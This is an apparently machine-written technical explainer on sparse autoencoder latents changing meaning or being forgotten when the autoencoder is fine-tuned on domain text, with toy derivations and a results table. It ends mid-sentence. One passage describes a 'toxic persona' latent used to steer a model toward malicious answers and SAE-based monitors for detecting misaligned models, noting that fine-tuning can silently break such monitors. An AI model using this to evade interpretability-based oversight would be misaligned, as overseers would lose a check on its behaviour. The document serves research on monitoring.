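# How sparse autoencoder latents are forgotten or change meaning during continued training on domain text

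## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and what fine-tuning changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model, in order to break those activations into parts a person can read. For every token (a word or a piece of one) a language model computes, at each layer, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Single entries of the vector mostly make no sense on their own. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum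 of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, and each member of the set is a latent. (Many papers say "feature" instead.)

An SAE has latents only for patterns that were frequent in its training text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) calls this limit feature blindness. Someone who works on chemistry or law may therefore train an existing SAE further on text from that field. By then other people have usually labelled its latents and built tools on them, and the extra training changes the weights that the labels described.

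### Encoding one token

In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, an SAE is an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ holds one number per latent, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\sigma$ is an activation rule that sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Latent $i$ consists of row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, entry $i$ of $b_{\text{enc}}$ and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and it fires on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$. The index $i$ is only a position in the matrices. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call their "Golden Gate Bridge" latent 34M/31164353, which means it has index 31,164,353 in an SAE with about 34 million latents.

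Suppose a made-up SAE has two-dimensional activations and three latents, labelled "money and lending", "official documents" and "chemistry". Their decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), the encoder rows are the same, and all biases are zero. If the token "bond" in "the city issued a bond" has the activation (2.0, 0.5), multiplying by the encoder rows gives the pre-activations 2.0, 0.5 and −0.8. If negative values become zero, only the money and documents latents fire, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1), which is the original vector. The token "the", with activation (0.3, 0.2), has pre-activations 0.3, 0.2 and −0.02.

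Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures reconstruction error, $S$ penalises latents for firing, and some designs add the auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. No term rewards a latent for having a clear meaning, so when latents are readable, it is a by-product of reconstructing a lot of text with few latents active at a time.

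### The activation rules

The oldest rule is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, combined with an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. The penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, so it shrinks activations below the values that give the best reconstruction. For the money latent on "bond", the best value minimises $(2.0 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 2.0 - \lambda/2$, or 1.8 when $\lambda = 0.4$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, identify this shrinkage as a drawback of L1. Pairing a smaller encoder row with a longer decoder column also lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by fixing decoder columns at length one or, as Templeton and colleagues do, by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

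TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token, setting the rest to zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). With $k = 1$ in the toy SAE, TopK keeps the 2.0 for "bond" and zeroes the 0.5. It also keeps the 0.3 for "the", although that value is hardly needed.

BatchTopK relaxes this by pooling a batch of $n$ tokens and keeping the $n \times k$ largest values in the pool. The two largest values in the toy batch both belong to "bond", so "bond" gets two latents and "the" gets none. But whether a latent fires on one token now depends on the other tokens in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues use a single global threshold instead, the average over many batches of the smallest value kept in each. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same arrangement.

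JumpReLU has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent from the start. It sets pre-activations below $\theta_i$ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the number of latents that fire. This count provides no gradient for the threshold, so they use an approximate gradient that is non-zero only when the pre-activation falls within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. A latent's threshold therefore moves only when some token brings its pre-activation into that window.

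### Measures, and what they leave out

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, write it, over $K$ tokens with mean activation $\mu$, as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu \rVert^2}$$

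On the two toy tokens, the denominator is 1.49. TopK leaves an error of 0.29, for an EV of 0.81, and BatchTopK leaves 0.13, for an EV of 0.91. L0 is 1 in both cases. For comparison, the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had an L0 below 300 and an EV of at least 0.65. The denominator depends on the text, so an EV of 0.7 on chemistry is not quite equivalent to an EV of 0.7 on web pages. Measuring EV on the same text before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem.

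Another measure is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The normalised version in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) runs from 0, the loss with the activations set to zero, to 1, the original loss. High scores are easy to reach because zeroing the activations damages predictions so badly. Gao and colleagues' SAE scored 98.2% on this kind of scale, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

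All of these treat the SAE as a whole. The meaning of a single latent comes from an explanation, a short description of what makes it fire, which a language model usually writes and scores. Templeton and colleagues, for example, had Claude 3 Opus rate how well activating text fitted a proposed description on a scale from 0 to 3. Explanations can be wrong even before fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge latent was labelled from its strongest examples but mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. So a poor fit between label and latent after fine-tuning is evidence of change only if somebody measured the fit beforehand.

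### What full fine-tuning moves

Full fine-tuning resumes training from the old weights on new text and updates the SAE's encoder, decoder and both bias vectors. Koriagin and colleagues did this with one billion tokens each of chemistry text, Russian text and United Nations debates. Thresholds also change, in a way that depends on the SAE's design. JumpReLU learns them along with the other parameters. Koriagin and colleagues trained with BatchTopK and then set thresholds on "the respective training datasets", which for a fine-tuned SAE presumably means the domain text. If so, the new threshold can alter how many latents fire on generic text (the broad kind the SAE first learned from) even where the vectors have barely changed.

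Fine-tuning the SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so a given token in a given context produces exactly the same $x$ before and after. If the old and new SAEs run over the same reference text and latent 4,012 behaves differently, the cause is in the SAE. Latents also keep their indices, because gradient descent updates rows and columns in place, so each new latent can be matched to the old one it was trained from. Separately trained SAEs can't be matched this way, and Brzozowski and Chung note that runs differing only in their random seed often end with qualitatively different dictionaries. Even after fine-tuning, a shared index doesn't guarantee similarity, so how much the new latent 4,012 resembles the old one has to be measured.

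Weights can also change without any change in function. With ReLU, doubling a latent's encoder row and bias and halving its decoder column leaves every reconstruction identical. TopK and BatchTopK keep only the largest activations, so the same rescaling changes the function by making that latent active more often.

Some methods of adaptation leave the old SAE's weights unchanged. One can add new latents and train only those, or, as Koriagin and colleagues prefer, freeze the old SAE and train a second one on what it misses. SAEs are also fine-tuned for purposes other than adapting to domain text. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes them briefly so that the language model predicts better when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. In that work, a rank-2 adapter, an extremely restricted weight update, achieved more than half of the gain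 from full fine-tuning.

### What depends on an index

Researchers look up a latent's label by its number in public databases such as Neuronpedia. After full fine-tuning, the lookup still returns the description written for the old weights, with no warning that the weights have changed.

Steering uses a latent's decoder vector. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" latent among the 2.1 million in an SAE for GPT-4o. Adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in models that had learned to give them. They call the latent #10, which is its rank by increase in activation, not its index. Its average activation also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and they propose such audits as an early-warning system.

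A monitor of that sort uses the encoder side, as do classifiers built on latents. Gao and colleagues fitted one-latent classifiers for 61 tasks, each with a weight and an offset matched to the latent's activation scale at the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a common benchmark that fits classifiers in the same way on a handful of latents. Such a classifier can fail after fine-tuning because its latent fires at a different strength, even if the latent still fires on the right tokens.

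Fine-tuning can therefore break steering, which uses the decoder, without breaking monitoring, which uses the encoder and threshold, or the reverse. A saved copy of a steering vector keeps working after the SAE is fine-tuned, because the language model it acts on has not changed. But a script that looks up the decoder vector of latent 4,012 in the newest SAE may steer toward something else.

### Changed text, changed model, changed SAE

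Three things can alter a latent's observed activations, and the literature does not always distinguish them. The latent's activation is $f_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the encoder row. New text changes which vectors $x$ occur. Fine-tuning the language model changes the $x$ that a given token produces. Fine-tuning the SAE changes $w_i$, $b_i$ and the threshold inside $\sigma$.

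An SAE can look damaged when only the text has changed. One of Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs had an explained variance (EV) of 0.719 on general web text, 0.571 on chemistry and 0.455 on Russian, though neither the SAE nor the model had been modified.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. They trained TopK SAEs on six base language models, kept the SAEs fixed, and measured the unexplained variance (1 − EV) in three settings. Switching from general text to chat transcripts on the same base model raised it by roughly 5%. Replacing the base model with its chat-tuned version added another 2–3%, so the change of text had the larger effect. Unexplained variance hardly rose for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to conversation data in those models' original training.

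They use "feature drift" for the model-changing case, in which the SAE is unchanged but its existing latents fire at different times and strengths because the language model underneath has been tuned. They ran base and chat models on identical tokens and kept the roughly 13–17% where the two activation vectors differed most. On those tokens, the number of latents that fired in both models divided by the number that fired in either was only 0.1 to 0.5. Selecting the most divergent tokens lowers this figure, so it doesn't represent text in general. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a similar result without selecting tokens this way. After a small Gemma model was trained on 2,000 reasoning examples, its raw activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the similarity for a frozen SAE's latent activations fell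 to 0.557.

Both results show that latent activations can be much more sensitive than the vectors they decompose. The results are only indirect evidence about a fine-tuned SAE, because fine-tuning the SAE changes its dictionary while the vectors stay the same. Meaning drift is a change in what the latent at a given index responds to or contributes, with the language model held fixed, so that the latent's old label no longer fits.

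### Forgetting and meaning drift come apart

Forgetting is a loss of reconstruction quality or usable latents on generic text after fine-tuning. It is distinct from meaning drift, since the toy SAE can have either one without the other.

Take the BatchTopK version, with an EV of 0.91 on its two tokens, and suppose fine-tuning on chemistry moves only the decoder bias, from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), because activations on chemistry text have a different average. Each latent keeps its encoder row, its threshold and its decoder vector. Each fires on the same tokens as before, at the same strength, and every label is as true as it ever was. Every reconstruction has now shifted by (0, 0.6), though, which leaves "bond" off by 0.6 and "the" off by 0.5, and EV on the two generic tokens drops to 0.59. (In SAEs that subtract the decoder bias before encoding, the shift would disturb the firing as well.)

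Suppose instead that the money latent and the chemistry latent exchange all their weights. $\hat{x}$ is still a sum of the same terms, only in a different order, so EV and L0 are unchanged on every text. But two of the three labels are now false, and a monitor for talk of lending would now detect chemistry. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce a clean swap. Partial changes are more plausible: some of a latent's inputs might move to a neighbour, or the latent might split or merge with another. The differing dictionaries that Brzozowski and Chung describe suggest that many sets of latents can reconstruct about equally well. A fine-tuned SAE with a perfect score on generic text may therefore still have many wrong labels, and finding them requires tracking latents individually.

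## How training on domain text moves a latent

Whether training on domain text changes a latent depends mostly on whether the latent fires on that text. This follows from the gradient of the training loss. The argument is a derivation with numbers from toy SAEs, so its claims about real SAEs are predictions rather than observations.

### The gradient for one latent

On a single token, let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of latent $i$, $w_i$ its encoder row and $f_i$ its activation. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j$, and the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation vector that the SAE misses. Moving $d_i$ by a small vector $\varepsilon$ moves $\hat{x}$ by $f_i\varepsilon$, which changes the squared error $\lVert r \rVert^2$ by $-2f_i\,(r \cdot \varepsilon)$ to first order. So

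$$\nabla_{d_i} \lVert r \rVert^2 = -2 f_i\, r$$

The encoder row acts only through $f_i$. While the latent fires, $f_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and moving $w_i$ by $\varepsilon$ changes $f_i$ by $\varepsilon \cdot x$ and $\hat{x}$ by that amount times $d_i$. This gives

$$\nabla_{w_i} \lVert r \rVert^2 = -2 (d_i \cdot r)\, x$$

and the same expression without the $x$ for the encoder bias $b_i$.

Gradient descent steps opposite to the gradient. It updates the decoder vector by adding a small amount of what the SAE failed to reconstruct, in proportion to how strongly the latent fired. It updates the encoder row by adding a small amount of the activation vector, in proportion to how well the unreconstructed part aligns with the decoder vector.

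In the toy SAE with latents for money, documents and chemistry, using TopK with $k = 1$, only the money latent fires on "bond", whose activation is (2.0, 0.5), and it leaves the residual (0, 0.5). The decoder gradient is −2 × 2.0 × (0, 0.5) = (0, −2.0), so a step with learning rate 0.01 moves the money latent's decoder vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02), slightly toward official documents. The encoder row doesn't move on this step because the residual is at right angles to the decoder vector. When several latents fire on a token, the step moves all their decoder vectors in the direction of the residual $r$, and the vector of the most strongly firing latent moves the most.

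Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive both terms for SAEs with tied weights, where the encoder row and the decoder vector are the same and the two gradients add. They minimise half the squared error, so their expressions lack the factor of 2. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) splits the gradient of a similar autoencoder into the same decoder and encoder terms.

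An L1 penalty adds $\lambda x$ to the encoder gradient, which becomes $(\lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot r)\,x$. If a latent fires on domain tokens but removes little error there, the penalty term is larger, and training subtracts domain activations from the latent's encoder row until it stops firing on those tokens. The latent also responds less to generic tokens with similar activations.

Neither gradient includes a term for generic text. Once the residual on domain text is small, the reconstruction error causes little further change in the latents, whatever they have come to mean. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that good reconstruction is not enough to preserve what individual latents mean. The study fine-tuned an existing SAE to follow a Pythia language model that had trained on synthetic text. Reconstruction largely recovered, but classifiers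 that used only the top few latents stayed worse, while those that used all of them did not. The language model had also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training the SAE.

### Latents that never fire on domain text

If a latent never fires on the domain text, $f_i$ is zero on every token and so is the decoder gradient. The encoder gradient is zero too, since the activation rule is flat where its output is zero: a small change to $w_i$ leaves the latent silent. L1 adds nothing. However many domain tokens go by, the reconstruction error never acts on this latent directly. (An auxiliary loss such as that of Gao and colleagues is an exception, since it trains latents precisely because they have been silent.)

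Such a latent can still change, because it shares some machinery with latents that do fire.

The decoder bias is one shared part. Its gradient is $-2r$ on every token, so if nothing else moved, training would shift it until the average residual on domain text was zero. Many SAEs also subtract this bias from the input before encoding. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, write the effective encoder bias of such an SAE as

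$$\hat{b}_i = b_i - w_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

A shift of the shared bias by (0, 0.6) therefore lowers the pre-activation of the toy documents latent, whose encoder row is (0, 1), by 0.6 on every token. On "bond" the pre-activation falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the latent stops firing, though its encoder row, its own bias and its decoder vector are unchanged. The shift does not affect the money latent, whose encoder row is (1, 0). Costa and Tolooshams prevent such shifts in their own SAEs by computing the subtracted vector once, as a median of the training activations, and keeping it fixed.

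Changes in thresholds can also affect when a latent fires. If a BatchTopK SAE's global threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5 during fine-tuning, a latent that usually fires at 0.4 on generic text stops firing there, even if its weights haven't changed. A JumpReLU latent's threshold can move even if the latent never fires on domain text, because a pre-activation just below the threshold is enough to move it.

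Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that whether a latent fires under TopK depends on every other latent's pre-activation. Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have pre-activations of 0.9 and 0.7 on a generic token. If domain training lengthens the second latent's encoder row by 40%, its pre-activation rises to 0.98 and it fires instead of the first, even though the first has not changed. With a fixed threshold, a change in one latent's pre-activation doesn't affect whether another fires.

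Input normalisation can also change whether a latent fires. Some SAEs expect activations divided by a constant that gives them a standard average length. If someone recomputes the constant on domain text where activations are 10% longer, every activation on generic text comes out 9% shorter than before. A latent with a bias of −0.5 that used to receive 0.54 from its encoder row now receives 0.49 and stops firing.

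Comparing weights would reveal none of these changes, because the cosine between the latent's old and new decoder vectors is exactly 1 in all four cases. Xu and colleagues report something like the reverse: decoder directions kept drifting after the latents' meanings, judged by hand from their strongest examples, had settled. They trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of a language model, starting each SAE from the previous one. This evidence is also indirect, because the language model was still training.

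The remaining routes do move the latent's own weights. One is leftover momentum in Adam, the usual optimiser, which steps along a running average of past gradients, scaled by their typical size. If fine-tuning resumes with the saved averages, a latent whose gradient has just become zero keeps moving for a while. This doesn't happen with a fresh optimiser, which starts with no momentum. With the common setting, in which the running average keeps 90% of its value at each step, a latent that the old training had been pushing steadily in one direction moves by about nine more steps' worth in total. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is less than 0.003 per weight.

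Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, could change a latent far more. Brzozowski and Chung train with a learning rate of 0.0003 on batches of 2,048 activations, so one billion tokens take about 488,000 steps. Adding a hypothetical weight decay of 0.01 would leave the encoder row of a latent that stays silent throughout training with 23% of its length. Only a latent that fires can regain length through its gradient. With ReLU and a bias that shrinks in proportion, the silent latent would later fire on the same generic tokens as before, at about a quarter of the strength. Under TopK or a fixed threshold, it would often not fire at all. Costa and Tolooshams train without weight decay, so this can't happen in their SAEs.

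Fixing decoder columns at length one is harmless for a silent latent whose column already has that length. But if the old SAE allowed other lengths and the fine-tuning code enforces length one, the first step rescales every column, and each latent then contributes too much or too little unless its encoder is adjusted to match.

### One latent, two inputs

A single latent in two dimensions illustrates the conflict between generic and domain text. Its encoder row and decoder vector are the same unit-length vector $d$, and there are no biases. For an input $x$, the activation is $f = d \cdot x$ and the reconstruction is $(d \cdot x)\,d$. The latent starts at $d = (1, 0)$, so it reconstructs the generic input $(1, 0)$ exactly.

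Suppose the latent is now trained only on the domain input (0.8, 0.6). It fires at 0.8 and reconstructs (0.8, 0), which leaves the residual (0, 0.6) and a squared error of 0.36. The encoder part of the gradient is zero because the residual is at right angles to $d$, and the decoder part is −2 × 0.8 × (0, 0.6) = (0, −0.96). A step with learning rate 0.1 gives (1, 0.096), and restoring unit length gives roughly (0.995, 0.096). Costa and Tolooshams show that, to first order, restoring unit length after a small step removes the part of the step along $d$ and leaves only the part that turns $d$, which in this example is the whole step.

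The latent keeps turning until it reaches (0.8, 0.6), where the domain error is zero and the cosine with its old direction is 0.8. On the generic input it now fires at 0.8 and reconstructs it as (0.64, 0.48), so the generic squared error has risen from zero to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which was the domain error before training.

For very small steps, the latent's path has an exact solution, $\tan\delta = 0.75\,e^{-2t}$, where $\delta$ is the angle between the latent and the domain input, and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps.

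| Learning rate × steps | Cosine with old direction | Generic squared error | Domain squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.009 | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.266 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.347 | 0.000 |
| No limit | 0.800 | 0.360 | 0.000 |

At first, the domain error falls much more than the generic error rises. By $t = 0.1$ the domain error has fallen by 0.086 and the generic error has risen by 0.009. Between $t = 1$ and $t = 2$ the domain error falls by only 0.010, while the generic error rises by 0.080. The generic error rises slowly at first because the latent started at the best direction for generic text, and near a minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. A real SAE that starts close to a minimum of its generic loss should show the same pattern, although it may quickly leave the region where that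 loss rises slowly.

Most SAEs don't tie their encoder and decoder weights, and untying them changes how the latent drifts. Suppose the decoder vector stays at unit length but the encoder row moves separately, starting from the same (1, 0). Since the encoder gradient is always a multiple of $x$, the row can only move along (0.8, 0.6), and it settles at (1.16, 0.12). Its dot product with the final decoder vector is 1, which Brzozowski and Chung show is necessary for one latent to reconstruct one input perfectly. The encoder row has a cosine of 0.995 with its old direction, while the decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.8 with its own. On the generic input, the latent now fires at 1.16, a little more strongly than before, but adds the wrong vector, and the generic error is 0.49. This drift would break steering but leave monitoring almost intact.

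A second, unused latent can remove the conflict. This example uses tied weights again, in an SAE with ReLU and no sparsity penalty, and places the second latent at (0, 1). On the domain input, the first latent fires at 0.8 and the second at 0.6, which together reconstruct (0.8, 0.6) exactly. This leaves no residual, so neither latent moves, and the first latent alone still reconstructs the generic input perfectly.

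With TopK and $k = 1$, the result depends on where the spare latent starts. If it starts at (0.6, 0.8), its response to the domain input is 0.96, higher than the first latent's 0.8, so TopK selects it and training turns it to (0.8, 0.6). The first latent never fires on domain text and stays at (1, 0), and both errors end at zero. If the spare latent starts at (0, 1), its response is only 0.6, so TopK selects the first latent for every domain token. The first latent then drifts just as it did alone, and the spare latent never gets a gradient. Spare capacity therefore prevents forgetting only if the spare latents fire on the domain tokens. Mixing generic text into the training also limits the first latent's drift, but with only one latent it can't make both errors zero.

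### What to expect from each group of latents

**Latents that fire on both kinds of text** should account for most of the direct damage. Averaged over domain tokens, the decoder gradient is

$$-2\,p\;\mathbb{E}[\,f_i\, r \mid \text{latent } i \text{ fires}\,]$$

where $p$ is the share of domain tokens on which the latent fires. How often it fires on generic text, or how much generic reconstruction depends on it, appears nowhere. Take a latent that fires on the word "bond" in any sense. On chemistry text, most of what the SAE misses about that word will concern chemistry, so the decoder vector picks up a chemical component, and afterwards it adds that component to sentences about municipal debt. If the old SAE already reconstructs the relevant domain tokens well, $r$ is small and the latent should stay close to where it was.

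A latent's direction can also move because of the other latents that fire on the same tokens. Costa and Tolooshams prove that in SAEs with tied, unit-length weights and no biases, a small gradient step on an input where exactly two latents fire makes their directions more nearly perpendicular. The cosine $\rho$ between the two falls by about $2\eta\rho\,(z_i^2 + z_j^2 - 2\rho z_i z_j)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations. With $\rho = 0.5$, both activations at 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the cosine drops from 0.50 to 0.49 in one step. Two latents that seldom fire together on generic text can overlap with little increase in loss. If they often fire together on domain text, training pushes them apart, and both may drift even though each still fires on the same concept. The effect should be weaker in ordinary SAEs, because Costa and Tolooshams also find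 that biases and separate encoder weights let overlap remain.

**Latents that fire only on generic text** should keep their decoder directions almost unchanged, apart from the brief drift caused by momentum. When and how strongly they fire can still change, through the shared bias, the thresholds, competition, normalisation and the shrinking of encoder rows. If one of these makes a latent fire on a domain token, it gets a gradient like any other latent, and its decoder direction can then move too. A lower threshold or a shift in the decoder bias could have this effect on many latents.

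**Latents that fire only on domain text** can move without any immediate effect on generic text, like the spare latent in the toy example. A generic SAE probably has few of them. Training may eventually make them fire on generic text too, because it adds multiples of domain activations to their encoder rows. Adding $c\,x_D$ to a row changes the pre-activation on a generic token $x_G$ by $c\,(x_D \cdot x_G)$. If activations on both kinds of text share a large common component, $x_D \cdot x_G$ is positive, so a positive $c$ raises the pre-activation. Subtracting a typical activation first, as Costa and Tolooshams do, should make this less common.

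When Koriagin and colleagues fully fine-tuned an SAE on UN debates, the number of latents firing per token on general text rose from 50 to 81. This kind of spillover could explain the increase, but so could the new threshold, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Learning rate and number of tokens

With plain gradient descent and small steps, a latent's movement depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, as in the table, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of tokens moves a latent to the same place. This rule fails for very large steps, because a latent can jump past the best direction or past the point where it stops firing.

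Latents that fire rarely on the domain text move more slowly during training. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average decoder gradient of an isolated latent shrinks in proportion to how often the latent fires on the training text. A latent that fires on 0.01% of domain tokens would thus take 100 times as long to close the same fraction of its gap as one that fires on 1%. Adam reduces this difference. In a simplified setting with known activations and fixed scaling, they find that the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates grows at least as the square root of the ratio of frequencies. Square-root scaling would make the delay in this case about tenfold. Their analysis concerns dictionary learning in general, but it does not require a random starting point.

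Adam also lets isolated firings move the weights a long way. It divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of a much longer running average of the squared gradient. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient that arrives after thousands of steps with zero gradient moves each weight by about 3.2 learning rates on that step, and by about 32 in total before the momentum dies away. These distances don't depend on the gradient's size, unless it is so small that the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero dominates the denominator.

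Over one billion domain tokens, again with Brzozowski and Chung's learning rate and batch size, a latent that fires in only one batch out of 10,000 gets about 49 such pushes, each moving a weight by roughly 0.01. If all the pushes were in the same direction, they would move each weight by 0.47, while a typical entry of a unit-length decoder vector with 768 entries is about 0.04. Real pushes partly cancel, so 0.47 is an upper limit. Even so, a billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate seems like enough to move almost any latent that fires on domain text most of the way to where the domain loss is lowest. A much shorter run could stop early on that path, when the rare latents would have moved least.

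## How much a fully fine-tuned autoencoder forgets

Koriagin and colleagues measured forgetting most directly, in billion-token runs on UN debates, chemistry text and Russian web text. Their SAE reconstructed the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B after the 24th transformer block. They had first trained the SAE with BatchTopK and $k = 50$ on Fineweb-edu, a large collection of educational web pages, which serves as the generic text.

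### The loss after a billion tokens

The table gives explained variance (EV) and L0 for the original SAE, full fine-tuning and three alternatives to full fine-tuning. Stitching copies the latents that changed most during full fine-tuning into the original SAE. The two "frozen" methods keep the original weights fixed and train 1,024 extra latents, either as part of the original SAE or as a second SAE that reconstructs the original's errors.

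| Domain text | Version of the SAE | Generic EV | Generic L0 | Domain EV | Domain L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | Original | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |
| | Stitching | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |
| | Frozen, new latents | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| | Frozen, second SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| Chemistry | Original | 0.719 | 50 | 0.571 | 47 |
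| | Full fine-tuning | 0.448 | 95 | 0.837 | 50 |
| | Stitching | 0.715 | 50 | 0.590 | 49 |
| | Frozen, new latents | 0.714 | 52 | 0.726 | 56 |
| | Frozen, second SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Russian | Original | 0.719 | 50 | 0.455 | 57 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.517 | 66 | 0.829 | 50 |
| | Stitching | 0.702 | 50 | 0.505 | 60 |
| | Frozen, new latents | 0.708 | 52 | 0.741 | 71 |
| | Frozen, second SAE | 0.719 | 50 | 0.725 | 62 |

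Full fine-tuning lowered generic EV by 0.204 for UN debates, 0.271 for chemistry and 0.202 for Russian. The unexplained share of generic variance nearly doubled, from 0.281 to between 0.48 and 0.55. On the domain text, the unexplained share fell by about half for UN debates and by more than two thirds for Russian. The SAE fine-tuned on UN debates lost more EV on generic text than it gained on the debates (0.204 against 0.157), while the one fine-tuned on Russian gained nearly twice as much as it lost.

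After chemistry training, the SAE had an EV of 0.448 on generic web text, even with nearly twice as many latents firing per token. That is about as low as the original SAE's 0.455 on Russian, which its training text hardly covered. The SAE had in effect become a chemistry SAE. Its EV on chemistry text was 0.837, well above the 0.719 that the original SAE reached on its own kind of text, presumably because 50 latents can explain more of the variance when the subject is narrower. Training an SAE on a single field from scratch also helps on that field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text explained 15–20% more variance there than broadly trained ones.

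These figures come from one SAE at one layer. Koriagin and colleagues report EV and L0 for full fine-tuning but not the effect on the language model's predictions, and they don't give the learning rate or the width of the original dictionary. They also report no control run that continued training for another billion tokens on generic text, so the effect of restarting training can't be separated from the effect of the new text.

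### How much the threshold contributes

All three fully fine-tuned SAEs have an L0 of exactly 50, the value of $k$, on domain text and between 66 and 95 on generic text. This supports the earlier inference that the researchers set the thresholds on domain text. If so, some of the loss on generic text might come from a badly placed threshold, which would be easy to fix.

But a new threshold can't explain the rise in L0 by itself. If fine-tuning had left every weight unchanged, reaching an L0 of 50 would take a higher threshold on UN debates, where the original SAE fires 56 latents per token, and on Russian, where it fires 57. A higher threshold can only lower the generic L0. Only chemistry, at 47, would need a lower threshold, and if L0 scales in proportion, generic L0 would then rise to about 53. The actual value was 95. So fine-tuning must have changed the encoder or the biases in a way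 that pushes more latents over the threshold on generic tokens.

It is less clear what those extra latents do to the reconstruction. If a latent with a unit-length decoder vector $d$ fires at strength $f$, switching it off turns the residual $r$ into $r + f d$ and changes the squared error by

$$f^2 + 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

Removing the latent lowers the error only if $r \cdot d < -f/2$, that is, if the reconstruction overshoots along $d$ by more than half of what the latent adds. With $f = 0.4$, removing it lowers the error by 0.08 if the overshoot is 0.3 and raises the error by 0.08 if the overshoot is 0.1.

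A higher threshold would recover some of the lost EV if most of the extra firings are chemistry latents responding to the wrong text. If the extra firings are useful, raising the threshold would lower EV further, and the table understates the damage. Extra latents usually raise EV. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that EV rose with L0 across a set of JumpReLU SAEs (correlation 0.75), and therefore compared SAEs only at similar L0. By that standard, the original SAE's 0.719 with 50 latents is not directly comparable to 0.515 with 81. The original would probably have scored higher than 0.719 with 81 latents, so the loss at equal L0 may exceed 0.204.

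A simple check would settle this without any further training. Run the fine-tuned SAE on generic reference text and raise its threshold until L0 is back to 50. If $\theta_{50}$ is that threshold and $\theta_D$ is the one fitted on domain text, the reported loss splits into two parts:

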